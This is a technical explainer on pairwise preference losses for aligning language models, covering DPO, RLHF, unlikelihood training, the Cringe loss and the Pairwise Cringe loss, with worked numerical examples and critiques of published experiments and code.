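# Pairwise preference losses for aligning language models, from the Cringe loss to relative preference optimisation

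## Preference pairs and how a loss learns from them

A preference loss is a training objective that adjusts a language model using judgements that one response to a prompt is better than another. Developers usually apply it late, after the model has learnt to predict text from a large corpus and to answer instructions from examples. Each item of training data is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected response. Preference pairs are appealing because people can often compare two answers more easily than they can write an expert one, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) observed in *Direct Preference Optimization*.

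That paper introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), the best-known loss of this kind. When it appeared in May 2023, many groups were struggling to reproduce the large laboratories' reinforcement-learning pipelines, according to *Lecture 6* of Lambert's course on post-training. Most openly released "aligned" models had only learnt from example answers. By that autumn, open models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 had shown that DPO worked at a useful scale, and dozens of variants followed. The Cringe loss came earlier, in 2022, from a different line of work.

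### From logits to the probability of a response

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each position it computes a logit, a raw number, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$P(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If a vocabulary has three tokens with logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. The probabilities always sum to one, so a token can gain probability only if others lose it.

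The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prompt and the tokens already written. A product of many small numbers soon becomes too small for a computer to store accurately, and Lambert, in *Course Prereqs*, adds that sums are easier to differentiate. Practitioners therefore work with logarithms:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

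Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response, $|y|$ is the response's length in tokens, and $\pi$ is the policy, which is the model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over responses. Every term depends on the prompt, but the sum only includes terms for the response's tokens. Each term is at most zero, so longer responses tend to have lower totals regardless of quality.

### What examples of good answers leave out

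Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on example responses. Its loss is the negative of the log-probability above, so each training step makes the example slightly more probable. Because the softmax makes the probabilities at each position sum to one, the other tokens there lose probability, roughly in proportion to how much each had. A harmless synonym loses probability just as a factual error does, because the data doesn't distinguish them.

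Training a model only on good answers can make bad answers more likely too. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) trained OPT-350M, a small open model, on only the preferred responses in HH-RLHF, a dataset of human judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness. The log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses rose together, and some rejected responses ended up more likely than their preferred counterparts. The two probably rose together because answers to the same prompt share a subject, a register and many words, so an update that makes one more likely does the same for the other. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned several pretrained models on preferred responses and found that the share of pairs the models ranked correctly hardly improved. This did not surprise them, since SFT gives the model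 no information about which of two answers is better.

### What a preference label records

Each label in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a set of 40,476 comparisons, combines the judgements of several annotators. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) showed three to five annotators two responses from different models and asked them to choose on a six-step scale, from "much better" for one to "much better" for the other. If any annotator marked both responses as invalid, the team dropped the sample. Otherwise, it kept the three annotations that agreed most and rounded their average, dropping the sample if those three lay more than two steps apart. Some pairs came out as ties, and the team left these out when it trained reward models.

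Most preference losses use only which response was preferred, not how strongly. Chen and colleagues noted in 2024 that the vast majority of datasets either had one rater per pair or published only the aggregate, so a pair that split raters 51 to 49 could look the same as a unanimous one. Close calls are common. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the researchers who had designed the labelling task agreed only about 60% of the time when picking the best of four responses, where guessing would give 25%. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) notes that a forced choice also hides a single person's indecision, because it records a clear judgement and an undecided one as the same datum.

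The label is also relative. Rating instructions in *Back to Blackwell* (2026) tell the judge to mark a response as somewhat better even when both fail the instruction, provided one fails by less. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) explain how relative labels can harm training. Suppose the preferred responses in a dataset deserve about 8 out of 10 and the rejected ones 6, while the model in training already writes answers worth 9. Every label is correct, yet making the preferred responses more probable may make the model worse. They found a real case in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, where models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct had written about 80% of the preferred responses. Training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on this dataset therefore raises the probability of answers that mostly came from weaker models. The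 experiments in *AIR* (2025) also suggest that absolute quality matters. Pairs scored 9 and 7 trained a model better than pairs scored 3 and 1, even though both kinds of pair have the same gap and the same label.

### The Bradley-Terry model and the longer route through a reward model

To turn labels into a loss, most methods assume that each response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of one response winning depends on the difference between two rewards. This is the Bradley-Terry model:

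$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The symbol $\succ$ means "is preferred to". Equal rewards give each response a 50% chance of being preferred, a lead of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Adding 10 to both rewards leaves these probabilities unchanged, so neither the formula nor the label distinguishes a pair of excellent answers from a pair of bad ones. The formula also rules out stable cycles, in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. In their survey of these methods, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) report that human preferences form such cycles when different qualities decide different comparisons, and that annotators differ in what they want. The formula is therefore best treated as a convenient approximation.

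Before DPO, the standard way to use it was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first trained a reward model, typically a copy of the SFT model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one. They then sampled responses from the policy, scored them with the reward model, and used a reinforcement-learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), to maximise

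$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The second term is the KL penalty. The KL divergence is the average, over responses drawn from the policy, of $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the SFT model. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as they diverge, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues gave two reasons for including it. The reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The procedure needs several large models and constant sampling. DPO avoids both by solving the same objective analytically and training the policy directly on the pairs.

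### Win rates and their error

Papers on preference losses mostly report win rates. AlpacaEval, the most common benchmark in these papers, has 805 prompts. The tested model and a fixed baseline model both answer each prompt, and a judge model compares the answers. The win rate is the average probability that the judge assigns to the tested model's answer being better. In version 2.0, GPT-4 Turbo is both the baseline and the judge. *SP^2DPO* (2026) still used this version, although far stronger models had appeared by then.

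Judge models favour long answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to be detailed. The paper corrects for this with a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice from the identity of the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the prompt. Setting the length term to zero gives the length-controlled win rate, an estimate of the result if both answers were equally long. This correction narrowed GPT-4 Turbo's range to between 41.9% and 51.6%. Across 38 models, it also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote between anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98. Some bias remains after the correction. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that the length-controlled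 win rate of one fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct varied between 23% and 29% when only the requested length changed.

Chance matters as well, because 805 prompts are a sample. If every prompt is a plain win or loss and the true rate is 50%, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{805}} \approx 0.018$$

or about 1.8 percentage points, which makes a 95% interval roughly 3.5 points wide on either side. Near a win rate of 10% the error is about 1 point. Hong and colleagues print a matching 1.77 in brackets beside two results for Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, on the first version of AlpacaEval: 48.37% after SFT and 50.63% after SFT and DPO. The gap is 2.3 points. Two independent win rates of this size differ by chance with a standard error of 2.5 points, so those two numbers alone give no reason to think that DPO helped.

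Researchers can compare two models more precisely on the same prompts by subtracting one model's result from the other's on each prompt, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends. This removes the noise that comes from some prompts being harder for both models. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that pairing, combined with averaging over repeated answers, can reveal differences several times smaller than would otherwise be detectable. A reader who has only two published averages cannot pair the results. None of these figures includes the variation between training runs that differ only in random seed.

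### One pair under different scores

A win rate measures the finished model, whereas the training loss is computed only from log-probabilities. A single invented pair shows how much training depends on how the loss uses them.

| | Tokens | Log-probability, policy | Log-probability, reference model | Log-ratio (policy minus reference) | Policy, per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred response | 40 | −50 | −52 | +2 | −1.25 |
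| Rejected response | 25 | −47 | −45 | −2 | −1.88 |
| Margin | | −3 | −7 | +4 | +0.63 |

The policy still gives the rejected response a higher total log-probability than the preferred one, −47 against −50. That difference of 3 makes the policy about 20 times as likely to produce the exact rejected text as the exact preferred text. But the preferred response has the higher average log-probability per token, −1.25 against −1.88, so its typical token has a probability of about 29%, compared with about 15% for the rejected response. The preferred response has the lower total only because it is 15 tokens longer.

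The log-ratio measures how far training has moved each response's log-probability. The preferred response has gained 2 and the rejected one has lost 2. Under the reference model, the rejected response was about 1,100 times as probable as the preferred one. It is now about 20 times as probable, which is progress. A loss built on log-ratios treats this pair as correctly ordered, but a loss built on total log-probabilities treats it as wrongly ordered. A loss built on per-token averages also treats the order as correct, but by that score it was already correct under the reference model, at −1.30 for the preferred response against −1.80 for the rejected one.

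Real models show the same split. Chen and colleagues define ranking accuracy as the share of pairs in which the model gives the preferred response the higher probability. On the AlpacaFarm validation set, Zephyr-7B-DPO reached 42% by total log-probability and 54% by log-probability per token. The total determines what the model generates, and Chen and colleagues caution that nobody knows how to sample from the per-token version. But the total also puts long answers at a disadvantage, and preferred answers are usually longer.

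### Where the losses part ways

The designer of a preference loss must choose more than the score. The Cringe loss penalises a rejected response token by token, so it needs a rule for choosing which token gains the probability that the rejected one loses. When a loss also compares the rejected response with a preferred one, as the Pairwise Cringe loss does, the designer must decide how far ahead the preferred response has to be before the penalty stops. DPO, IPO and SLiC all compute a margin but penalise it differently, so as the margin grows, the pressure to widen it may fade, stop or reverse. SimPO and ORPO do not use a reference model, so they need another way to keep the policy from drifting.

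The margin between a preferred and a rejected response can widen while both become less probable. One way to try to stop the preferred response from losing probability is to score each response alone, as good or bad, which also removes the need for pairs. Relative preference optimisation instead makes more comparisons, setting a preferred response to one prompt against rejected responses to others. This requires a way to determine which prompts are similar enough for the comparison to be meaningful. The choice of loss also depends on the data, since a loss that works well on responses sampled from the model being trained may do badly on a fixed set written by weaker models.

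## The Cringe loss: penalising a rejected response token by token

The most direct way to penalise a rejected response is to lower the probability of each of its tokens. Unlikelihood training, which the Cringe loss set out to improve on, does exactly this. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, introduced it to stop language models from repeating themselves. When their model always chose its most probable next token, 43% of the short word sequences in its continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. To cross-entropy, the usual loss for language-model training and SFT, Welleck and colleagues added a term that lowers the probability of tokens already present in the context. For one unwanted token with probability $p$, the term is

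$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UL}} = -\log(1-p)$$

The penalty for a token is about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.01, 0.69 when $p$ is 0.5 and 4.6 when $p$ is 0.99. The penalty for a whole response is the sum of the penalties for its tokens.

### Where the lost probability goes

The formula contains only the unwanted token's probability, but that probability depends on every logit through the softmax. If $n$ is the unwanted token and $j$ is any other, the gradients are

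$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{UL}}}{\partial z_n} = p_n, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{UL}}}{\partial z_j} = -\frac{p_n}{1-p_n}\,p_j$$

Training moves each logit against its gradient, so the unwanted token's logit falls and all the others rise. Each of the others rises in proportion to its token's current probability, regardless of whether that token would be a good replacement.

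Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration*, objected that unlikelihood training also pushes up irrelevant tokens, meaning those that are neither the correct token nor unwanted at a given position. In its original use, unlikelihood training has a partial safeguard, because the cross-entropy term for the correct token pushes all other tokens down. With equal weights, the two pushes on an irrelevant token cancel when the unwanted token has a probability of 0.5, and the upward push is stronger above that. This safeguard is missing for a rejected response, which doesn't come with a correct token for each position.

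They found another flaw, which arises when several tokens are unwanted at the same position. Suppose two unwanted tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1. The penalty on the first raises the second's logit by more than the second's own penalty lowers it. This can't happen with a rejected response, which has only one token at each position.

Their remedy was to compare the unwanted tokens with the correct one directly:

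$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CT}} = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{n} e^{z_n - z_{\text{correct}}}\Big)$$

No other logits appear in this loss, so it gives the irrelevant tokens no gradient. Jiang and colleagues trained GPT-2 small on Wikipedia articles and measured what share of the four-token sequences in its most probable continuations were repeats. The share was 51% with cross-entropy alone, 34% with token-level unlikelihood training and 0.8% with the new loss, compared with 1.1% in human text. The improvement over unlikelihood training may not come only from the contrast between tokens, because the new loss penalised tokens from only the previous 60 positions, while unlikelihood training penalised tokens from the whole preceding context. The new loss also made the model much worse at predicting short passages, raising its perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on 50-token texts from 26 to 64.

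A rising logit does not guarantee a rising probability, however. For a small step, the change in a token's probability is approximately

$$\Delta p_j \approx p_j\Big(\Delta z_j - \sum_i p_i\,\Delta z_i\Big)$$

A token gains probability only if its logit rises by more than the probability-weighted average. Unlikelihood training raises the logits of probable tokens most, so these tokens gain most of the probability that the unwanted token loses, and a rare token can lose probability even if its logit rises. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) derives the same proportional rise in logits for reinforcement learning. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) proves that when a few tokens hold nearly all the probability, what one of them loses goes mainly to the others.

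*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this concentration the squeezing effect, and finds that it is worst when the penalised token was already improbable. That analysis concerns a loss that pushes down $\log p$ itself. The gradient of unlikelihood training points in the same direction but is multiplied by $p_n/(1-p_n)$. For a token with a probability of 1%, this makes the gradient 99 times smaller, so unlikelihood training barely penalises improbable tokens. The squeezing effect doesn't depend on language or on deep networks, since *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduces it in a simple softmax classifier.

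The objection to unlikelihood training therefore needs refining. Most of the probability removed from a penalised token goes to the tokens that were already likely, which helps if the next most likely token is good and does harm if it is equally bad.

### Borrowing a replacement from the model

Jiang and colleagues' contrast needs the correct token at every position, but people who mark a chatbot's reply as bad rarely supply those tokens. In *The Cringe Loss*, Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022) instead took the alternative token from the model's own predictions. "Cringe" stands for "contrastive iterative negative generation".

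The data consist of positive sequences, which the model should imitate, and negative sequences, which it should avoid. They need not come in pairs. Positive sequences receive the usual cross-entropy loss. For each token of a negative sequence, the procedure is as follows:

1. Run the model on the prompt and the preceding tokens to obtain a logit for every token in the vocabulary.
2. Set the negative token aside and keep the $k$ highest logits among the rest.
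3. Sample one of those $k$ tokens, with probabilities given by a softmax over their logits.
4. Compare the negative token's logit $s^-$ with the sampled token's logit $s^+$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Cr}} = \log\big(1 + e^{s^- - s^+}\big)$$

The loss is 2.13 when the negative token leads by 2, 0.69 when the logits are equal and 0.13 when the negative token trails by 2. It has the same logistic shape as the reward-model loss for a preference pair, but compares two tokens instead of two responses. Its gradient lowers $s^-$ and raises $s^+$ by the same amount, $\sigma(s^- - s^+)$.

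The full objective is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{Cr}}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the weight of the negative examples. Adolphs and colleagues used $k = 5$ and tried values of $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 5.

"Iterative" in the name refers to a further round of training. The trained model writes new responses to the training prompts, and a classifier trained on the original labels marks each one as positive or negative. These responses join the dataset, and training starts again. The second round therefore penalises mistakes the model itself makes after the first.

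### Four tokens under both losses

A small example, not taken from any of the papers, separates the effect of the contrast from that of the top-$k$ cut-off. Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens, A to D, and the negative token is B. The Cringe columns give the average gradient over all the alternatives the procedure might sample.

| Token | Probability | Unlikelihood | Cringe, k = 3 | Cringe, k = 2 |
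|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | −0.214 | −0.268 | −0.288 |
| B (negative) | 0.30 | +0.300 | +0.472 | +0.442 |
| C | 0.15 | −0.064 | −0.143 | −0.154 |
| D | 0.05 | −0.021 | −0.061 | 0 |

A negative gradient means that the logit rises. With $k = 3$, the three alternatives have a total probability of 0.70, so A has a 0.50/0.70 = 71% chance of being the sampled token. When A is sampled, its gradient is −0.30/(0.30 + 0.50) = −0.375. The entry for A is the product of this chance and this gradient, −0.268.

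With $k = 3$, every token except B is eligible, so the cut-off has no effect and only the contrast remains. The contrast alone raises poor replacements more than unlikelihood training does, giving token D 13% of the total upward push instead of 7%. In general, without a cut-off, the average Cringe gradient on token $j$ is the unlikelihood gradient divided by $p_n + p_j$, which enlarges the push most for the least probable tokens. The procedure seldom samples D, but when it does, the loss pushes D's logit up strongly because it is far below B's.

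The probabilities follow the same pattern. For a small step on the logits, unlikelihood training gives about 95% of B's lost probability to A and nearly all the rest to C, while D's probability falls very slightly. The Cringe loss with $k = 3$ gives 86% to A, 13% to C and 1.5% to D. With $k = 2$, the procedure can never sample D, so its logit doesn't change, and its probability falls. The cut-off, not the contrast, protects against promoting poor tokens. In a real network the logits share weights and can't move independently, so these figures describe the push the loss applies, not the exact result of an update.

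The losses also differ in how strongly they penalise an improbable token. If many continuations are plausible, the negative token might have a probability of 1% and the sampled alternative 2%. Unlikelihood training then applies a gradient of 0.01 to the negative token, and the Cringe loss applies 0.33. The Cringe penalty depends on the ratio between the two probabilities, so it stays strong until the negative token is much less likely than the alternatives.

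### The 2022 experiments

Adolphs and colleagues tested the loss on three dialogue tasks. They compared it with unlikelihood training and with Director, a model that has a second output layer trained to recognise unwanted tokens. The first three results columns below give the percentage of acceptable replies, and the last gives F1, which measures word overlap with a human reply.

| Method | Safe replies, trained classifier | Safe replies, Perspective API | Replies without contradiction | FITS dialogue, F1 |
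|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 59.4 | 77.2 | 79.3 | 14.9 |
| Unlikelihood | 86.7 | 93.8 | 92.3 | 17.5 |
| Director | 95.2 | 100.0 | 94.7 | 16.8 |
| Cringe, one round | 94.5 | 97.5 | 95.3 | 17.8 |
| Cringe, two rounds | 99.9 | 99.9 | 96.5 | 17.8 |

The safety task started from a 400-million-parameter version of BlenderBot, Meta's chatbot, trained on Reddit conversations. Reddit users often answer abuse with abuse, and the model did the same. The training data for this task included toxic and harmless comments by Wikipedia contributors, and the test measured how often the model replied safely to toxic comments. The team also measured F1 on ConvAI2, a set of casual dialogues, to check that the model could still hold an ordinary conversation. The score rose slightly, from 15.9 to 16.6.

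The classifier that scored the test had also labelled the model's responses for the second round, so the model could have gone from 94.5% to 99.9% by learning to satisfy this particular classifier without becoming safer. That is unlikely, because the Perspective API, a separate service for scoring toxicity, also rated 99.9% of the replies as safe. But the Perspective scores weaken the case for the Cringe loss over its rivals. Director scored 100%, and the first-round lead over unlikelihood training shrank from 7.8 points to 3.7. Safe replies could also be evasive. The model answered one string of insults by saying it was sorry and asking about pets, and the F1 test on casual dialogue would not detect this habit.

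For the contradiction task, the team trained the same small model on DECODE, a dataset in which people had marked whether each reply contradicted the conversation so far. One round of Cringe training raised the share of replies without contradictions from 79.3% to 95.3%, and a second raised it to 96.5%. A trained classifier again scored the replies.

FITS is a broader test, with 22,000 conversations between people and chatbots on many topics. The people marked each reply as good or bad. Here the team used BlenderBot 2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model that can search the internet. The Cringe loss beat unlikelihood training by only 0.3 F1 points on average. The second round brought no overall gain: F1 rose from 17.5 to 18.0 on familiar topics but fell from 18.4 to 17.8 on topics absent from the training data. Adolphs and colleagues suggested overfitting as one possible reason.

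This work is now dated. It used small conversational models and tasks that targeted obvious faults in chatbots of that generation, such as answering insults with insults.

### Penalising every token

The Cringe loss treats every token of a bad response as a mistake. If the response is "The capital of Australia is Sydney", only the last word is wrong, yet the loss also penalises "The", "capital" and the rest. *Negative Self-Distillation* (2026) raises this objection to unlikelihood training, and adds that the penalty is harshest on tokens such as punctuation, which a model often predicts with near certainty. The unlikelihood loss grows without limit, but its gradient on the token's logit equals the token's probability, so a correct comma with a probability of 0.97 receives almost the maximum push of 1.

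The Cringe loss has the same weakness, and its cut-off gives less protection in such places. Once the procedure excludes the comma, the five most likely alternatives may have a combined probability of only 2.5%. A token with a probability of 1% then has a 40% chance of becoming the replacement, even if it is ungrammatical.

Cross-entropy on the positive sequences raises the probability of common words and punctuation that the penalty lowers, so the outcome depends on the balance between the two terms. *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies unlikelihood training to incorrect solutions and keeps its weight small to avoid unstable training. Another option is to use the probability $p$ of the unwanted token as the loss, which *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues,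 2025) analyses. The gradient of this loss on the token's logit is $p(1-p)$. When $p$ is 0.95, that is only about 0.05, compared with 0.95 for unlikelihood training. Some later preference losses instead give different weights to different tokens.

### Trusting the model's alternatives

Adolphs and colleagues acknowledged that their method assumes a model good enough to provide reasonable replacements. Evidence from mathematics supports relying on the model's existing probabilities, at least when the model is capable and the mistakes are its own. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 problems by penalising its wrong answers without rewarding its right ones. The model became more likely to solve a problem at least once in $k$ attempts, for $k$ up to 256, and often matched standard reinforcement learning. They attribute this to probability moving from the wrong steps to alternatives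 that were already plausible under the model.

Mu and colleagues had less success with a fixed set of wrong solutions, chosen because the model gave them high probability. They hoped that penalising these would spread probability over more promising lines of reasoning. On six mathematics benchmarks, the larger of their two main models averaged 38.8% after training on selected correct solutions alone and 37.0% when they added the penalty. For the smaller model, the figures were 26.2% and 25.6%. The two studies differ in too many ways to show that the source of the mistakes explains their different results.

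Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) gave the Cringe loss a harder test in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, where they trained the chatbot BlenderBot 3x on feedback from members of the public. In trials with a 3-billion-parameter version, a reward model labelled earlier replies as good or bad. Training on only the good replies raised the share of new replies that it labelled good from 83.3% to 90.3%. Adding the bad replies through the Cringe loss left that share almost unchanged, at 90.4%, but raised F1 against expert-written replies from 16.6 to 17.5.

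When the team then added unsafe replies as further negative examples, safety in the most hostile conversations rose only from 59.8% to 64.8%, while the reward model's approval fell to 71.3%. The team got far better results by using polite attempts to change the subject as positive examples in hostile conversations and as negative examples in harmless ones. Safety in the hostile conversations reached 99.6%, and approval stayed at 90.4%. Adding unsafe replies probably helped so little because, when someone goads a model into abuse, several of its top alternatives are abusive too, so swapping one for another achieves little. The Cringe loss was useful in the harmless conversations because the model already had good alternatives there.

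### Treating a comparison as a verdict

The Cringe loss needs each response to be labelled good or bad, but a preference pair only shows which of two responses was preferred. The obvious way to apply the loss to pairs is to label every preferred response good and every rejected response bad, even when the rejected one is a decent answer that was only slightly worse.

Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Some things are more CRINGE than others*, tried this conversion on 10,000 human comparisons from AlpacaFarm, a benchmark for following instructions. They started from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model whose win rate after SFT was 36.7%. One round of the Cringe loss raised it to 45.9%, while DPO trained on the same pairs reached 50.2%. A second round of the Cringe loss, with new responses labelled by a reward model, raised the win rate to 47.7%. PPO reached 48.5%, a difference well within the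 sampling error for 805 test prompts.

The crude conversion thus captured much of the benefit of preference training, but it penalises a rejected response no matter how far ahead the preferred one already is. The Pairwise Cringe loss, introduced in the same paper, reduces the penalty as that lead grows.

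## The Pairwise Cringe loss: penalising only until the preferred response is ahead

Turning preference pairs into good-or-bad labels penalises decent responses that were only slightly worse than the ones people preferred. It can also train the model to both imitate and avoid the same text, because when annotators rank several responses to one prompt, a middling response wins some pairs and loses others.

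Xu and colleagues proposed keeping the good-or-bad loss but reducing it as the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, so a decent rejected answer loses only some of its probability.

### A gate on the binary loss

For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, the margin is the difference in their log-probabilities under the policy:

$$M = \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi(y_l \mid x)$$

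The binary loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{Bin}}$ is the one from the previous section, with cross-entropy on the preferred response plus $\alpha$ times the Cringe penalty on the rejected one. The Pairwise Cringe loss multiplies it by a gate $g$ between 0 and 1:

$$g = \sigma\!\left(\frac{b - M}{\tau}\right), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{Pair}} = g \,\mathcal{L}_{\text{Bin}}$$

The bias $b$ is the margin at which the gate is half open, and the temperature $\tau$ sets how gradually it closes. The settings that Xu and colleagues report include $b = -10$ and $\tau = 10$, which give these values:

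| Margin | −30 | −10 | 0 | 10 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate, $g$ | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Slope, $g(1-g)/\tau$ | 0.011 | 0.025 | 0.020 | 0.011 | 0.002 |

The gate is already half shut when the rejected response is still about 22,000 times ($e^{10}$) as probable as the preferred one. That ratio corresponds to a gap of 10 in log-probability, which is modest for two long texts. In the invented pair from the first section, the preferred response had a total log-probability of −50 and the rejected one −47, so the margin is −3 and the gate is 0.33. Before training, the margin was −7 and the gate was 0.43.

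The gate multiplies the cross-entropy term as well as the penalty. Once the preferred response is well ahead, the model therefore stops learning to imitate it, even if it is an excellent answer that the model still rarely produces.

### The gradient through the gate

The gate depends on the policy, so the product rule gives the gradient two terms:

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{Pair}} = g\,\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{Bin}} \;-\; \frac{g(1-g)}{\tau}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{Bin}}\,\nabla M$$

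The term with $\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{Bin}}$ is the token-level path, the gradient of the binary loss scaled down by the gate. The term with $\nabla M$ is the sequence-level path. Training moves against the gradient, so this path raises the margin, making the whole preferred response more probable relative to the whole rejected one. DPO's update has the same direction, and its reference model affects only the size of the update for each pair. The Pairwise Cringe loss sets that size without a reference model.

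When the policy ranks a pair very wrongly, the gate is almost fully open and nearly flat, so most of the gradient comes through the token-level path. The gate is steepest at $M = b$. When the policy already ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin, both paths contribute little gradient.

The Cringe penalty itself turns out to contribute little. The best values of $\alpha$ that Xu and colleagues found were between 0.005 and 0.01, whereas the 2022 experiments with the original loss used values from 0.5 to 5. Take the invented pair with $\alpha = 0.01$ and the log-probabilities summed, as in the equations. The cross-entropy of the preferred response is 50, and the Cringe penalty adds almost nothing to it, so $\mathcal{L}_{\text{Bin}}$ is about 50. The sequence-level path then has a weight of

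$$\frac{0.33 \times 0.67}{10} \times 50 \approx 1.1$$

compared with 0.33 for the cross-entropy in the token-level path. A typical token of the rejected response has a probability of about 15%. The sequence-level path pushes its logit down with a strength of about 1.1 × 0.85 = 0.94, while the Cringe penalty contributes at most 0.33 × 0.01 = 0.0033.

On these figures, the gate accounts for nearly all of the drop in the rejected response's probability, and the Cringe term contributes very little. This weakens the argument for the top-$k$ cut-off, which was supposed to keep poor tokens from gaining probability, because the sequence-level path has no cut-off. It raises the other logits at each position in proportion to their current probabilities, as unlikelihood training does.

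Multiplying by $\mathcal{L}_{\text{Bin}}$ also has the side effect of making the loss push harder on pairs with long preferred responses, regardless of quality. Long responses have higher total cross-entropy, and at the same margin, a preferred response with a cross-entropy of 300 receives six times the sequence-level push of one with a cross-entropy of 50.

### Sums in the equation, averages in the code

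The margin equation uses the log-probability of each whole response, which is a sum over tokens, but the code in Xu and colleagues' appendix averages over tokens. For the invented pair, averaging changes the margin from −3 to +0.63 and the gate from 0.33 to 0.26.

With $\tau = 10$, the margin has to move by 20 for the gate to fall from 0.73 to 0.27. Summed log-probabilities of long responses easily differ by that much, but averages per token seldom differ by more than 1 or 2, which hardly changes the gate. *AIPO* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, an open model, to compute the log-probabilities of two sets of preference pairs. One set was UltraFeedback, with responses written by other models, and the other contained responses written by Mistral itself. The table applies the gate to the average log-probabilities of each set, with $b = -10$ and $\tau = 10$.

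| Pair | Margin, summed | Gate | Margin, per token | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | −3 | 0.33 | +0.63 | 0.26 |
| UltraFeedback, average | +99.6 | 0.00002 | +0.79 | 0.25 |
| Mistral's own responses, average | +2.6 | 0.22 | +0.003 | 0.27 |

Individual pairs vary widely around these averages. Still, with a gate on summed log-probabilities, the model would learn almost nothing from a typical UltraFeedback pair but would learn from a typical pair of Mistral's own responses. A gate on per-token averages would multiply every loss by about a quarter, making the method close to the binary Cringe loss with smaller training steps. It would also weaken the sequence-level path. If the code averages the cross-entropy too, the path's weight for the invented pair falls from more than three times that of the cross-entropy term to less than a tenth of it.

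The published code may not have produced the published results. Xu and colleagues also tried a hard gate, which applies the full binary loss when the margin is below $b$ and none when it is above. They report $b = -10$ for the first round of training and $b = 10$ for the second, and the code for this version also averages over tokens. A per-token margin below −10 would require the rejected response's typical token to be 22,000 times as probable as the preferred response's. Practically no pair is that lopsided, so the loss would have been zero in the first round and the model would have learnt nothing. Yet its win rate on AlpacaFarm rose from 36.7% to 47.8%. The experiments may have used sums, or the settings may be on another scale. Anyone reimplementing the loss should choose one form of the margin and tune $b$ and $\tau$ for it, because the reported values make little sense for averages.

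### What the gate takes for granted

The gate is based on the idea that the model has nothing more to learn from a pair once its responses are far enough apart. Xu and colleagues argue that the model's capacity is better used on pairs whose probabilities are closer. This is plausible when training has opened the gap. But the margin measures the policy's current probabilities, not how far they have moved, so a pair can begin training with a wide gap. A rejected response may be improbable because it is long, or because another model wrote it in an unfamiliar style. The UltraFeedback figures show how large such a gap can be. With summed log-probabilities, the model would miss most of what it could learn about quality from these pairs, because it already seems to order them correctly before training. DPO subtracts the reference model's margin, so every pair starts with a margin of zero.

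Length also distorts the margin in the other direction. If the preferred response is much longer than the rejected one, its total log-probability may remain lower however well the model has learnt the preference. The gate then stays open, and the loss continues to apply to that pair.

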